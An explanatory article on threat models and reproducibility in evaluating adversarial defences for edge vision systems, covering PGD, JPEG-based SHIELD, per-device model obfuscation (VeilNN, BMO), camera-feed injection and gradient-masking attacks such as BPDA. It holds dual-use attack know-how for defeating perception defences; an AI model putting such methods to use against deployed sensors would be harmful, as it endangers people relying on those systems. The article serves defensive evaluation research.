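# Threat models and reproducibility in evaluating adversarial defences for safety-critical edge perception

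## Edge perception, adversarial examples and threat models

Edge perception means recognising objects or scenes from sensor data on the device that carries the sensor, without a remote server. Examples include driver-assistance cameras that read road signs, drones that steer around obstacles, and battery-powered cameras that count the people in a room. Keeping the computation on the device avoids the delay of sending data to a data centre and back, works without a network connection, and keeps video private. Developers usually train the neural network on a large server and then compress it to fit the device, as Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues explain in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of security on such devices.

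Someone who changes an input to these networks slightly, but in the right way, can often make them give a wrong answer. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) puts the literature on adversarial examples at more than 3,000 papers, many of which propose defences. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, researchers have a history of testing defences against weak attackers, only for stronger attackers to break them later. A robustness figure therefore means little until the reader knows what the test allowed the attacker to know and do, and whether anyone else can repeat the test.

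### What runs on the device

A camera chip records light through a mosaic of colour filters, so the device must first turn the raw signal into an ordinary picture. In the room-occupancy detector of *A Multi-Modal IoT Node for Energy-Efficient Environmental Monitoring with Edge AI Processing* (2025), a low-power processor fills in the missing colours, corrects the white balance and shrinks the image. It then runs a version of YOLOv5, a widely used object detector. The network is quantised, meaning that its weights are stored at low precision, in this case as 8-bit integers. It needs about a quarter of the memory it would need with the usual 32-bit numbers.

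Few products act on a single frame. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a traffic-sign reader on a small Nvidia board that passes its detections to a tracker, which links boxes from one frame to the next. The reader then steadies the labels and writes them to a memory buffer. The driver monitor in *Real-Time In-Cabin Driver Behavior Recognition on Low-Cost Edge Hardware* (2025) places a time filter between the network and the alert. The device brakes, beeps or opens a gate only after these stages. To change that action, an attack's effect has to survive the whole chain, and testing the network alone leaves out much of it.

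All stages share limited power, memory and time. *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (Le, Le and Vo, 2026) separates boards with graphics or neural accelerators, which draw 5 to 25 watts, from microcontrollers, which run on milliwatts. A typical microcontroller in the survey has 320 KB of fast working memory, but MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, needs 1.7 MB even in 8-bit form. The object detector in *Tiny Collaborative Inference for Occlusion-Robust Object Detection* (2026) fits on a larger chip, using 411 KB of a 1 MB limit, but takes 2.4 seconds per frame. A defence that ran this detector twice and compared the outputs would take nearly five seconds per frame.

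Some defences add little delay. In *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025), compressing each picture as a JPEG before classifying it raised the time per image from 5 to 8 milliseconds, though on a desktop graphics card. Diffusion purification, which uses an image generator to redraw the picture and try to remove the attacker's changes, is much slower. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that it takes 5.5 to 17 seconds per image and about 7 GB of graphics memory. *DRIFT* promotes a rival defence, so its figures may be too high, but even a tenth of the shortest time would be far over the driver monitor's limit of 60 milliseconds per frame.

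Adversarial training, which means training the network on attacked images with their correct labels, looks better suited to small devices because it adds no computation once the network is running. However, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports that networks need considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary images. Small networks that classified accurately after ordinary training could end up giving the same answer to every input when trained adversarially.

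These limits may explain a gap in the review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues. About a third of the attack papers covered adversarial attacks, but none of the 44 defence papers addressed them. However, the search required phrases such as "on-device inference" or "TinyML", so it would have missed defences that computer-vision researchers described in other terms.

### Adversarial examples and how to find them

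Let $x$ be an image, $y$ its correct label, and $f$ a classifier that gives each class $c$ a score $f(x)_c$. Croce and colleagues define a successful adversarial perturbation as a change $\delta$ for which

$$\arg\max_{c} f(x+\delta)_c \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \delta \in \Delta .$$

An adversarial example is an image $x+\delta$ for which the classifier gives its highest score to a wrong class. The change $\delta$ to the original image $x$ must belong to $\Delta$, the set of changes the attacker may make. In most papers, $\Delta$ contains every change that moves no pixel value by more than the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. The definition assumes that no permitted change alters the true label, so a picture of a cat remains a picture of a cat.

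On CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, the attacker's budget is usually 8/255. Each pixel's red, green and blue values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change each value by up to 8, or about 3% of the full range, which a person would hardly notice.

The standard way to look for such a change is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Training a network means adjusting its weights $\theta$ to lower a loss $L(\theta,x,y)$, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. PGD keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss:

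1. Start from a random image $x^0$ within $\varepsilon$ of the original $x$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, which shows for each value whether raising or lowering it would make the answer worse.
3. Move every value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the harmful direction.
4. Pull any value that has strayed beyond the budget back to its edge, keep all values between 0 and 255, and return to step 2.

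Mądry and colleagues write one round as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\right)\right),$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is their name for the set $\Delta$ and $\Pi$ stands for the pulling back in step 4. Take a pixel value of 120 with a budget of 8. It may end anywhere from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 117, the step is 2 and the gradient always points upwards, it moves to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127, then stops at 128.

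The number of attack steps considerably affects measured accuracy. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD examples and then attacked it with this same budget and step size. The network classified 87.3% of unmodified test images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 56.1% under a single-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Recent practice is a little more thorough. For example, *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) ran twenty steps, each a quarter of the budget, from three random starting points and kept the worst result for each image.

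PGD relies on useful gradients to find adversarial examples. A defence can make the gradients uninformative without removing the adversarial examples, which is called gradient masking. PGD then fails even though the model is no more robust. Exposing gradient masking requires an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the specific defence.

### Scores for classifiers and detectors

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right under every permitted change. Researchers usually can't compute it exactly, because that would mean checking every $\delta$ in $\Delta$, so they report accuracy under the attacks they tried. Croce and colleagues point out that this is only an upper bound, because a failed attack doesn't prove that no permitted change would cause an error. Certified defences provide a mathematically guaranteed lower bound on accuracy within a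 stated threat model, though this bound is often far below the true value.

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the stated goal. It is not simply 100% minus robust accuracy. In the twenty-step test above, 54.2% of all images ended up misclassified, but 12.7% were already misclassified before the attack. If those stayed wrong, the attack caused errors on 41.5% of all images. The network had originally classified 87.3% correctly, so the success rate was about 48%. The rate would have been lower if the attacker had needed one particular wrong label. Papers use different denominators and goals, so success rates quoted without them are hard to compare.

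Object detectors need another measure because they output a set of boxes, each with a confidence score. A box counts as correct if it overlaps a real object's box closely enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and lets in more false boxes. Average precision (AP) is the area under the resulting curve of precision against recall. The Pascal VOC convention requires an overlap of 0.5, while the COCO convention averages AP over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 and gives lower figures for the same detector. AP combines missed objects and false detections, so a fall in AP does not show whether an attack hid people or created false detections.

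### Goal, knowledge and capabilities

A threat model describes the attacker that a defence should withstand. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and treats it as part of the defence itself, on the grounds that a scientific claim must be falsifiable. Without a threat model, the claim that a network is robust is unfalsifiable if the developer can dismiss any successful attack as too strong to count. If the claim instead covers any change at all, it is false, because an attacker could swap the picture for a different one. A stated threat model fixes in advance which attacks count against the defence. If a defence is claimed to withstand changes of up to a certain size, a successful attack with larger changes may be worth knowing about, but it does not refute the claim.

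Attackers can have different goals. An untargeted attacker wants any wrong label, while a targeted attacker wants a particular one. Hiding a pedestrian from a person detector has different consequences from making it report one that isn't there. An attacker may also try to slow the detector down, which an accuracy score would not measure. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports a detector on an Nvidia edge board that ran at only 13 frames per second under such an attack, and at 43 after hardware-aware training.

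A white-box attacker knows the whole model. A grey-box attacker knows part of it, such as the architecture without the weights, or sees its confidence scores. A black-box attacker sees only its final decisions. Publications draw these boundaries differently. NIST counts attacks that read confidence scores as black-box, while the black-box attacker in *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on self-driving systems, is not allowed to query the target at all. This attacker can apply a manipulation fixed in advance or use a transfer attack, which is developed on a surrogate model (a stand-in for the target) in the hope that it also works on the target.

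Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, even when the weights are hidden. Cryptographers have long followed the same rule, known as Kerckhoffs' principle. A defence may still rely on a small secret, such as new random numbers for each image, as long as the owner can easily replace it and nobody can work it out by querying the system.

Capabilities cover the perturbation budget, the number of queries and the attacker's point of entry, and researchers disagree about what to assume for them. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 practitioners for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* and concluded that academic threat models are often too generous, for instance in the number of queries they allow. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) draw on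 an examination of deployed systems with millions of users to argue that most relevant attackers cannot make tiny changes to pixels, and that attackers do not have to keep their changes tiny.

Carlini and colleagues accept that small pixel budgets represent real threats poorly, but argue that a network which fails under such a budget will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too. This judgement is plausible, and it makes a low score at 8/255 a reason to distrust a defence, but a high score is only weak evidence that the defence will withstand stickers on a road sign. The survey by Grosse and colleagues also does not apply directly to edge devices, because it covered industry at large, and a thief who takes a camera off a pole may get the whole model with it.

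### Pixels, cables and scenes

PGD as described above is a digital attack that edits an image's pixel values directly. This allows a clean experiment, but on a working device the attacker first needs a way to access those values.

An attacker can inject data behind the sensor. According to *Signing Right Away* (2025), the processor in nearly all modern cameras accepts any data arriving over the image sensor's link as genuine, and commercially available adapters can feed it fabricated video. *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (2024) demonstrated a similar attack over the kind of network that connects a car's camera to its driver-assistance logic. The tool briefly halted the camera's stream, sent packets containing a prepared frame with a stop sign, and restarted the camera. The detector correctly identified the sign in the injected frame, so improving its robust accuracy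 would not have helped. The remedy is to authenticate the camera's data.

An attacker can also use electromagnetic interference to disturb the signal inside the camera from outside, without altering the scene or the cable. This can leave coloured strips across the picture. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) proposes detecting this interference using pixels that manufacturers shield from light for calibration. Because no light reaches these pixels, unusual variation in their readings points to interference.

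An attacker can alter the physical scene without access to the device. NIST cites black and white stickers that caused a classifier to misread road signs. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that covers part of a scene and misleads a model. The natural limit on a patch is its area in square centimetres, within which the attacker can use any pattern, however conspicuous. The patch has to work despite changes in distance, angle and light, and despite the limits of the camera. Evtimov and colleagues noticed that physical attacks on video were unstable, close to the attacker's goal in some frames and far from it in others. A tracker that waits for several frames might therefore weaken an attack that looks strong on still photographs, or it might lose a person whom the detector finds only intermittently.

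### A roadside person detector

An invented example shows how much the wording of a robustness claim matters. A town mounts a camera at a pedestrian crossing. A small board on the pole runs a quantised person detector at ten frames per second, and a warning sign lights up for drivers when the detector finds a person at the kerb in three out of five consecutive frames. The supplier says the detector "is robust to adversarial attacks, including patches".

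No test could settle that. It leaves open how large the patches are, who designed them and whether the designer knew the model. It is also unclear whether a single missed frame would count as a failure. The supplier could write this instead:

- Goal: the attacker wants the sign to stay dark for a full second after a person reaches the kerb.
- Knowledge: the attacker has the network's weights, the preprocessing code, any defence and the three-out-of-five rule.
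- Capabilities: the attacker may wear one flat printed pattern of up to 40 by 40 centimetres on the chest, in daylight, 5 to 20 metres from the camera, and cannot touch the camera, the cable or the board.
- Claim: the sign lights within that second in at least 90% of attacked crossings, against 98% without a pattern, with no more than one false alarm an hour.

Anyone with a printer can now try to refute the supplier's claim. Suppose a tester designs a pattern against the released weights and sends volunteers across 200 times, and the sign lights 165 times (82.5%). If the true rate were 90%, chance alone would typically shift the result by about two percentage points, so this result is strong evidence against the claim. An attack using a two-metre-wide banner or a fabricated video stream would not refute it, because the claim doesn't cover either. The town may well worry about both, in which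 case it needs a different claim from the supplier. A PGD test at 8/255 would provide almost no evidence either way, because the attacker in this threat model cannot alter pixels directly and the pattern need not be faint.

The three-out-of-five rule also affects how often the sign triggers. Suppose the pattern lets the detector find the person in only 40% of frames. If frames were independent, any given run of five would trigger the sign about 32% of the time. But a pattern that works at one angle tends to keep working until the person turns, so frames are not independent, and the town would need to test the whole chain to find the actual rate.

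### Reproducing a number and replicating a claim

Suppose the supplier's own trials gave 93%. Another team could rerun the supplier's code and weights on the supplier's recorded video and see whether it gets 93% again. Or it could print new patterns, recruit new volunteers and see whether the sign still lights at least nine times in ten.

The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" for consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, and "replicability" for consistent results across studies that each gather their own data on the same question. Older computing papers may use the terms differently, because the ACM, the main professional society in computing, aligned its definitions with this usage only in August 2020 (*The State of Reproducibility Stamps for Visualization Research Papers*, 2024). In machine learning, replication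 generally means that a different team writes its own code, perhaps uses different data, and reaches qualitatively similar results (*What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, 2024).

Attempts to reproduce results often fail because the necessary materials are unavailable. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to release both the source code and the exact trained model. They report that one team re-examining a set of defences from 2018 spent five times longer rebuilding them than attacking them. For edge devices, the release should also include the software that converts the network to 8-bit form. The microcontroller detector that took 2.4 seconds and 411 KB had needed 3.2 seconds and 759 KB with a different converter, and the choice of converter also affected its accuracy.

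A reproducible result can also be misleading. Repeating the seven-step attack on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues should give an accuracy of about 50.0%. It would still be wrong to claim that half the images withstand a perturbation budget of 8/255, because increasing the attack to 20 steps lowers accuracy to 45.8%.

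## What the attacker is assumed to know: a compression defence and a captured device

Mądry and colleagues gave their attacker the full weights of the network. Many defences come with results against an attacker who knows much less, and who may not even know the defence exists. Such results can be accurate but are weak evidence of safety, because they hold only while the attacker stays ignorant. Some developers of SHIELD, a defence based on JPEG compression, later helped to attack it at four levels of knowledge, which allows a direct comparison.

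### How SHIELD works

A JPEG encoder splits a picture into 8×8-pixel blocks and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, from a flat tone to fine checks. It divides the strength of each pattern by a divisor from a table and rounds the result. Fine patterns generally get larger divisors because people hardly notice them. A fine pattern of strength 14 with a divisor of 40 gives 0.35, which rounds to zero, so the pattern disappears. A coarse pattern of the same strength with a divisor of 5 gives 2.8, which rounds to 3, and the decoder restores it as 15. Lower quality settings use larger divisors.

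Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018), in *SHIELD*, reasoned that adversarial changes lie largely in this fine detail, so compressing a picture before classifying it should remove much of the attack. However, heavy compression also reduces accuracy on unattacked pictures, from 75.6% to 67.7% at a quality setting of 20. SHIELD therefore retrains the classifier on compressed pictures, once for each of four settings (20, 40, 60 and 80), and combines the votes of the four resulting networks. It also picks one of the four settings at random for each block of a new picture, so that an attacker cannot predict exactly how the picture will be compressed.

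The compression takes little computing time. On a desktop processor, plain JPEG took about 2 milliseconds per image and the randomised version about 3. A median filter, another common way to smooth out noise, took at least 14 times as long as plain JPEG. Intel's video hardware made JPEG up to 24 times faster. The compression step also works in front of an existing network, and many cameras already contain a JPEG encoder.

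Those timings leave out the four networks, which need the most memory and computation. Das and colleagues used ResNet-50, a standard classifier with about 25 million weights. Four copies take up roughly 100 MB even in 8-bit form, and every frame has to pass through all of them. A board with a graphics accelerator might manage this, but a typical microcontroller could not. A small device would more likely use only the compression step, and the results for the full system would then not apply.

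### The result against an unaware attacker

Das and colleagues tested SHIELD on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their attacker had the weights of the original, unprotected network but knew nothing about the compression or the retraining. Without an attack, the unprotected network classified 75.59% of images correctly. A single-step attack with a budget of 4/255 cut this to 18.40%, a drop of 57.19 percentage points. With SHIELD, accuracy under the same attack was 59.29%, a drop of 16.3 points from the original 75.59%. About 3.5 of those points come from the defence, which lowered accuracy on unattacked images to 72.11%.

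A multi-step attack did more damage to the unprotected network, leaving it at 7.49% accuracy, but less to SHIELD, which kept 65.63%. The extra steps had tuned the perturbation to a network without compression, and SHIELD's compression then removed much of that tuning. An attacker who knew about SHIELD would have tuned the perturbation to survive it. Das and colleagues discussed two ways that other researchers had proposed to get gradients past JPEG's rounding step, but tried neither. They thought it unclear whether one of them would work against their randomised version.

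### The 2019 re-evaluation

In *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*, Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019) attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with twenty steps of PGD and a budget of 16/255, four times the budget behind the 16.3-point figure. Five of the six authors had worked on SHIELD. The attacker aimed for the label that the network under attack considered least likely, which should be the hardest to reach.

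The attack replaced the rounding in SHIELD's JPEG step with a differentiable approximation, and the networks' vote with an average of their scores. To handle SHIELD's random settings, the attacker compressed each image at all four qualities and averaged over those too. When the attacker had all four networks, each step therefore used 16 sets of scores.

| What the attacker knows | Images given the attacker's label | Images still classified correctly |
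|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 63.3% |
| The architecture, but not that there is a defence | 0% | 38.1% |
| The architecture, the defence and its settings, but no weights | 0% | 21.4% |
| All of that and the weights of one of the four networks | below 64.3% | 20.3% |
| Everything | 64.3% | 1.7% |

Learning about the compression let the attacker reduce accuracy from 38.1% to 21.4%, using four substitute networks trained on JPEG images. Having one of SHIELD's four real networks instead worked hardly any better. Keeping the weights secret did prevent the attacker from choosing the label. That helps against someone trying to pass as a particular employee at a face-recognition gate, who needs one specific label, but a car that misreads a stop sign is in danger whatever it reads instead. A single-step attack at the same level caused more errors than PGD did, so 21.4% is not the lowest accuracy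 possible without the weights.

The choice of measure also affects what counts as an improvement. Cornelius and colleagues trained a second set of four networks from scratch, so that their weights were less alike than those of four networks with a common parent. The fully informed attacker's success rate fell from 64.3% to 48.9%, but accuracy under that attack rose only from 1.7% to 2.2%, or five images in a thousand.

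These figures are not directly comparable with the original ones, because the two papers differ in more than the attacker's knowledge. The re-evaluation used a larger budget and a different attack, and it also corrected a fault in the released code. Cornelius had noticed that adversarial images which fooled another implementation of SHIELD failed against the public one. The public code cropped every test image to its centre, and the original attacks had not allowed for this. Further experiments showed that the cropping contributed significantly to the published robustness. Removing it probably also explains most of the fall in accuracy without an attack, from 72.11% to 63.3%, since the sampling error for 1,000 images would typically be only about 1.5 points.

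*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner comparison for plain JPEG in front of a ResNet-50, with the budget fixed at 4/255 and only the attacker's knowledge and method changing. Accuracy was 70.30% without an attack and 65.68% against an attacker who ignored the compression. It fell to 8.72% when the attacker computed gradients through a smooth version of JPEG. It fell further, to 5.19%, when the attacker had less access and could only run the defence, and so trained a small network to imitate it. A fully informed attacker could use the imitation too, so accuracy against full knowledge is at most 5.19%, not 8.72%. These attacks ran for only ten steps. With 400 steps, accuracy on a subset of the images was 0.26%.

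Some forms of compression hold up better. The same tests included a neural compressor that fills in realistic detail when it reconstructs a picture. It kept 34.5% accuracy at 4/255 under the strongest ten-step attack against it, though 400 steps reduced this to about 19%. JPEG also gave some protection in *DRIFT*, a 2026 paper on attacking simulated robot arms (unrelated to the purification defence of the same name). A small patch in the wrist camera's view made the robot fail at nearly every task. JPEG at quality 50 cut the attack's success rate to 2%, but including JPEG in the attack's optimisation raised it to 28.7%. The compression still stopped most attempts, but this was one adaptive attack in a short supplementary test, and a more determined attacker might well do better.

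### One captured unit

Cornelius and colleagues considered it realistic for an owner to keep the weights confidential, for example by running the model on a server. But a camera or car that anyone can buy contains the weights.

Song, Yan and Tan (2019), in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, describe how an attacker could exploit the use of identical networks in driver-assistance systems. Manufacturers install the same network in every vehicle and leave it unchanged until the next software update. An attacker can extract it from the software or from the memory of one purchased unit, study it at leisure and then attack all the others. An image that fools one unit will fool any other that receives the same pixels, because the networks are identical. Adversarial training does not solve this, because the attacker can extract the adversarially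 trained network too.

Song and colleagues proposed giving every vehicle a different network. While the car's computer is idle, it retrains several networks from randomly altered copies of the factory version. Adversarial examples computed on the factory network fooled a new network 7% to 17% of the time. The new networks vote, and strong disagreement raises an alarm. In tests on an Nvidia Jetson board, running the networks one at a time and stopping as soon as the answer was clear reduced computing time by up to four-fifths, though retraining any network would be difficult on cheaper devices.

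Extracting a model does not always give the attacker everything an attack needs. *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* (2023) points out that backpropagation, which computes the gradients PGD needs, is disabled in on-device models. One way round this is to find the public network that the developer adapted for the app, attack that, and use the resulting adversarial examples on the app.

### VeilNN

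Two October 2026 papers by largely the same group propose that the vendor alter the network slightly for each device before shipping it. In both, the attacker unpacks an app with ordinary reverse-engineering tools, reads the whole model inside and uses it to compute adversarial examples. The attacker then uses these examples against other people's devices, in what the papers call a cross-node attack.

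Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, introduce VeilNN. It first rearranges the network without changing what it computes. It adds groups of neurons whose contributions cancel out, splits layers into parallel branches and merges unrelated layers. This makes the original harder to recover, but it cannot stop an adversarial example from working on another unit, because two networks that compute the same function make the same mistakes. That protection has to come from noise in the weights. VeilNN factorises a weight matrix as $W=U\Sigma V^{T}$, where $\Sigma$ is a diagonal matrix of singular values. These set how strongly the layer amplifies different combinations of its inputs. Unit $k$ then receives

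$$W_k = U(\Sigma+\Delta_k)V^{T},$$

with its own random $\Delta_k$.

The paper argues that this noise makes the best direction of attack differ between units, and bounds the success rate by a multiple of the cosine of the angle between two units' best directions. The argument assumes small noise, for which the bound is nearly useless, so the case for VeilNN rests on its experiments. For example, if no singular value changes by more than 10%, the paper's formula gives a cosine of at least 0.98, which means the two directions almost coincide.

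The experiments used handwritten digits, CIFAR images and ImageNet, with networks ranging from a simple multilayer perceptron to a vision transformer. Any wrong label counted as a success for the attacker. At the recommended noise levels, an average of 49.19% of attacks on other units failed, ranging from 43.74% for PGD to 57.71% for a single-step attack. The altered networks lost an average of 3.29% of the original's performance. Adversarial training scored 0% at every attack strength. This would be strange if the test counted every attempted attack, and it suggests that the test included only images that had already fooled the captured unit. If so, the 49.19% measures how often an attack that fools the captured unit fails on another, rather than robust accuracy.

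Retraining the network separately for each device came closest to matching VeilNN's protection. It stopped 44% of attacks at the smallest budget and 30% at the largest, while VeilNN stopped 57% and 35%. A vendor with few devices might prefer retraining because it needs no new technique.

### Boundary-Aware Model Obfuscation

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Boundaries*, use a simpler method called BMO. It treats each row of a weight matrix as an arrow with a length and a direction, keeps the length and adds random noise to the largest entries of the direction:

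$$w_i' = m_i\,\frac{d_i+\Delta d_i}{\lVert d_i+\Delta d_i\rVert},$$

where $m_i$ is the length of row $i$ and $d_i$ its direction. Take the row (3, 4), which has length 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). If the noise lowers the larger entry to 0.6, the new direction points equally along both axes, and rescaling to length 5 gives about (3.54, 3.54). The vendor does this once per copy, without any retraining.

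The reasoning is that lengths matter more for ordinary images, while directions shape the boundary between classes, where adversarial examples lie. An ablation supports this in part. Noise in the directions stopped 45% of attacks on average, compared with 12.5% for noise in the lengths. But the directions also mattered for ordinary images, where noise in them lowered accuracy by up to 6.55 points, compared with about 2 points for noise in the lengths.

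In BMO's main result, 68.68% of cross-device attacks failed, against 22.32% for the best competing defence. This figure is not comparable with VeilNN's, although it looks much better, because BMO's tests counted an attack as successful only if the network gave the particular wrong label the attacker wanted. That criterion can be misleading, as in the SHIELD re-evaluation, where attacks produced the chosen label in 0% of cases but accuracy still fell to 21.4%. BMO's comparison also omits separate retraining, the strongest rival in the VeilNN paper.

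BMO's figures are lower on harder images. Its headline result comes with 97.54% accuracy without attacks, a level typical of handwritten digits. On ImageNet, it stopped between 39% and 62% of attacks, depending on the network, in a supplementary test using APGD, a stronger version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The supplement lists the attack budget as 0.02 of the pixel range in the text but 0.05 in the table, so the attack's strength is unclear. The defence still worked after conversion to 16-bit numbers, with a loss of a few points, but many small devices use 8-bit numbers.

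### Whether the attacker knew about the defence

In both papers, the attacker usually holds one altered copy and attacks it as if it were an ordinary network. The VeilNN paper treats transfer attacks as the natural adaptive attack and includes one, which succeeded 54% of the time. The BMO supplement reports 13 kinds of attack, all general-purpose. Neither paper's main experiments include an attacker who uses the defence's own procedure. Such an attacker could add fresh noise to the captured copy many times, then look for a change to the image that fools all the variants together. Cornelius and colleagues did much the same with SHIELD's random compression settings, and the experiment would be fairly easy to run.

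Both papers test what happens if the original network leaks. Against VeilNN, attacks on other units succeeded 45.5% of the time when the attacker had one captured copy, and 80.0% when the attacker had the original. When the original network behind BMO leaked, the defence stopped at most 45.99% of attacks, even at its strongest noise setting.

An attacker may be able to approximate the original weights without a leak. BMO adds independent noise to the same weights in every copy and leaves the layout alone, so averaging the weights of several copies cancels much of the noise. Averaging sixteen copies would leave roughly a quarter of the noise. VeilNN varies the layout partly to prevent this kind of reconstruction. For an app, an attacker may need only a few extra accounts to collect copies, a possibility that *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Users*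 (2021) raised.

Zhang, Fang and Chang (2023), in *Adaptive Attractors*, measured how collecting copies affected an earlier defence of this type, which adds a different decoy component to each buyer's network. The attackers' success rate rose in proportion to the number of copies they combined, but with a revised decoy it levelled off at about 15%. But these attackers could only submit images and see the labels. An attacker who had unpacked the model might find the decoy and remove it.

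Both October papers also test only digital attacks, which leaves open whether either defence would stop a printed patch.

### How far a secret model can be relied on

Secrecy does make attacks harder. Without SHIELD's weights, the attacker could not obtain a chosen label. In the robot experiments, a patch computed on one model made a closely related model fail in at most 25% of the tasks it could otherwise do, compared with nearly 100% for the original model. An evaluation can fairly include an attacker who lacks the weights if the model runs on a guarded server or on a few devices in locked rooms. It can also fairly limit the number of tries where each one is conspicuous, as at a staffed border gate.

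These conditions rarely hold for long in a mass-market product. Suppose a manufacturer sells 10,000 identical units, and each year every unit has one chance in 10,000 of reaching someone who can extract the model. The secret has about a 37% chance of surviving the first year and less than a 1% chance of surviving five. A software update can replace the model, but the attacker can unpack the update too. Protected areas of the processor make extraction harder, although Tsiatsikas and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly found ways past them. A model kept on a server may also be vulnerable if the vendor publishes a smaller version for phones. According to *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022), attacks computed on the phone version worked on the server's model up to 100% of the time, and having the phone version cut the number of queries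 an attacker needed by a factor of 10 to 100.

Hiding the existence of a defence is even weaker protection than hiding the weights. Cornelius and colleagues observe that so few defences are known that an attacker can try each in turn. *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression* (2026) criticises an earlier test of a compression defence as unrealistic because the attacker left the defence out of the attack calculation, even though the designs of standard compression formats are public. A per-device secret fits Kerckhoffs' principle better, provided that losing one does not expose the rest. Published results for VeilNN and BMO suggest that losing one still exposes the others considerably.

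A single robustness figure cannot show any of this. If a developer reports only the result against an attacker with full knowledge, separate copies for each device look worthless, because an attacker who has a particular copy can attack it as before. JPEG looks excellent, at 65.68%, if the developer reports only the result against an unaware attacker. Reporting both, along with the levels in between, shows the owner how much protection each kind of leak would remove. The comparison works only if the images, the budget and the attacker's goal stay the same throughout, and if each level includes every attack available to someone who knows less. For devices sold in quantity, the evaluation should also vary the number of captured units. The main results for VeilNN and BMO cover one captured copy or the original network, but not several captured copies, so a manufacturer cannot tell from them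 whether losing five units is much worse than losing one.

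## Thirteen defences that failed against stronger adaptive attacks

The fully informed attack on SHIELD replaced JPEG's rounding step with a differentiable approximation and averaged over the random compression settings. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, had already used both techniques against defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They examined the nine accepted papers that claimed robustness against a white-box attacker without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on gradient masking. New attacks broke six of those completely and one partly, under the threat model each paper had specified.

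The other two papers used forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' method kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 of the pixel range (about 8/255). A variant kept 15% at roughly half that budget, close to the 16% its developers had reported.

### Three ways to lose a gradient

Athalye and colleagues speak of "obfuscated gradients" when masking follows directly from how a defence is built. They distinguish three kinds.

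Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because some step of the defence is not differentiable. Thermometer encoding, one of the seven defences, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising it to 0.69 leaves the row unchanged, and just above 0.7 one digit flips. Between flips the gradient is zero, so PGD cannot use it to choose which way to move the pixel. The developers wrote an attack for these rows of digits and measured 50% accuracy with perturbations of up to 0.031.

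Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defence. Another of the seven defences resizes each picture to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels and pads it to 331 at a random position. This allows about 12,500 combinations, and a gradient computed for one may be of little use for the next. The developers attacked a small fixed set of combinations, which reduced accuracy to 32.8% on images the network had originally classified correctly. They said that attacking many more combinations was computationally impossible.

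Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when a defence passes the image through a long chain of computations. PixelDefend, for example, uses an image generator to redraw the input pixel by pixel into a more probable image. Computing a gradient through such a chain multiplies many factors. Over 100 steps, a gradient that shrinks by 10% at each step falls to about 0.003% of its original size, while one that grows by 10% at each step reaches almost 14,000 times its original size.

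### BPDA and EOT

Backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, deals with steps that have no useful gradient. Suppose a defence puts a preprocessing step $g$ in front of a classifier $f$, and $g$ changes the picture only slightly, so that $g(x)\approx x$. The attacker runs the real defence forwards, but treats $g$ as if it did nothing when computing the gradient:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

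The attacker runs the current image $\hat{x}$ through the preprocessor $g$, computes the classifier's gradient at the result, and uses it to update $\hat{x}$. This gradient is approximate, so the attack may need more steps. If $g$ is not close to the identity function, the attacker can substitute any differentiable function that resembles it. For thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues replaced each abrupt digit with a smooth ramp. The substitute should be used only in the backward pass, because using it in the forward pass as well made the attack many times weaker against thermometer encoding and useless against PixelDefend.

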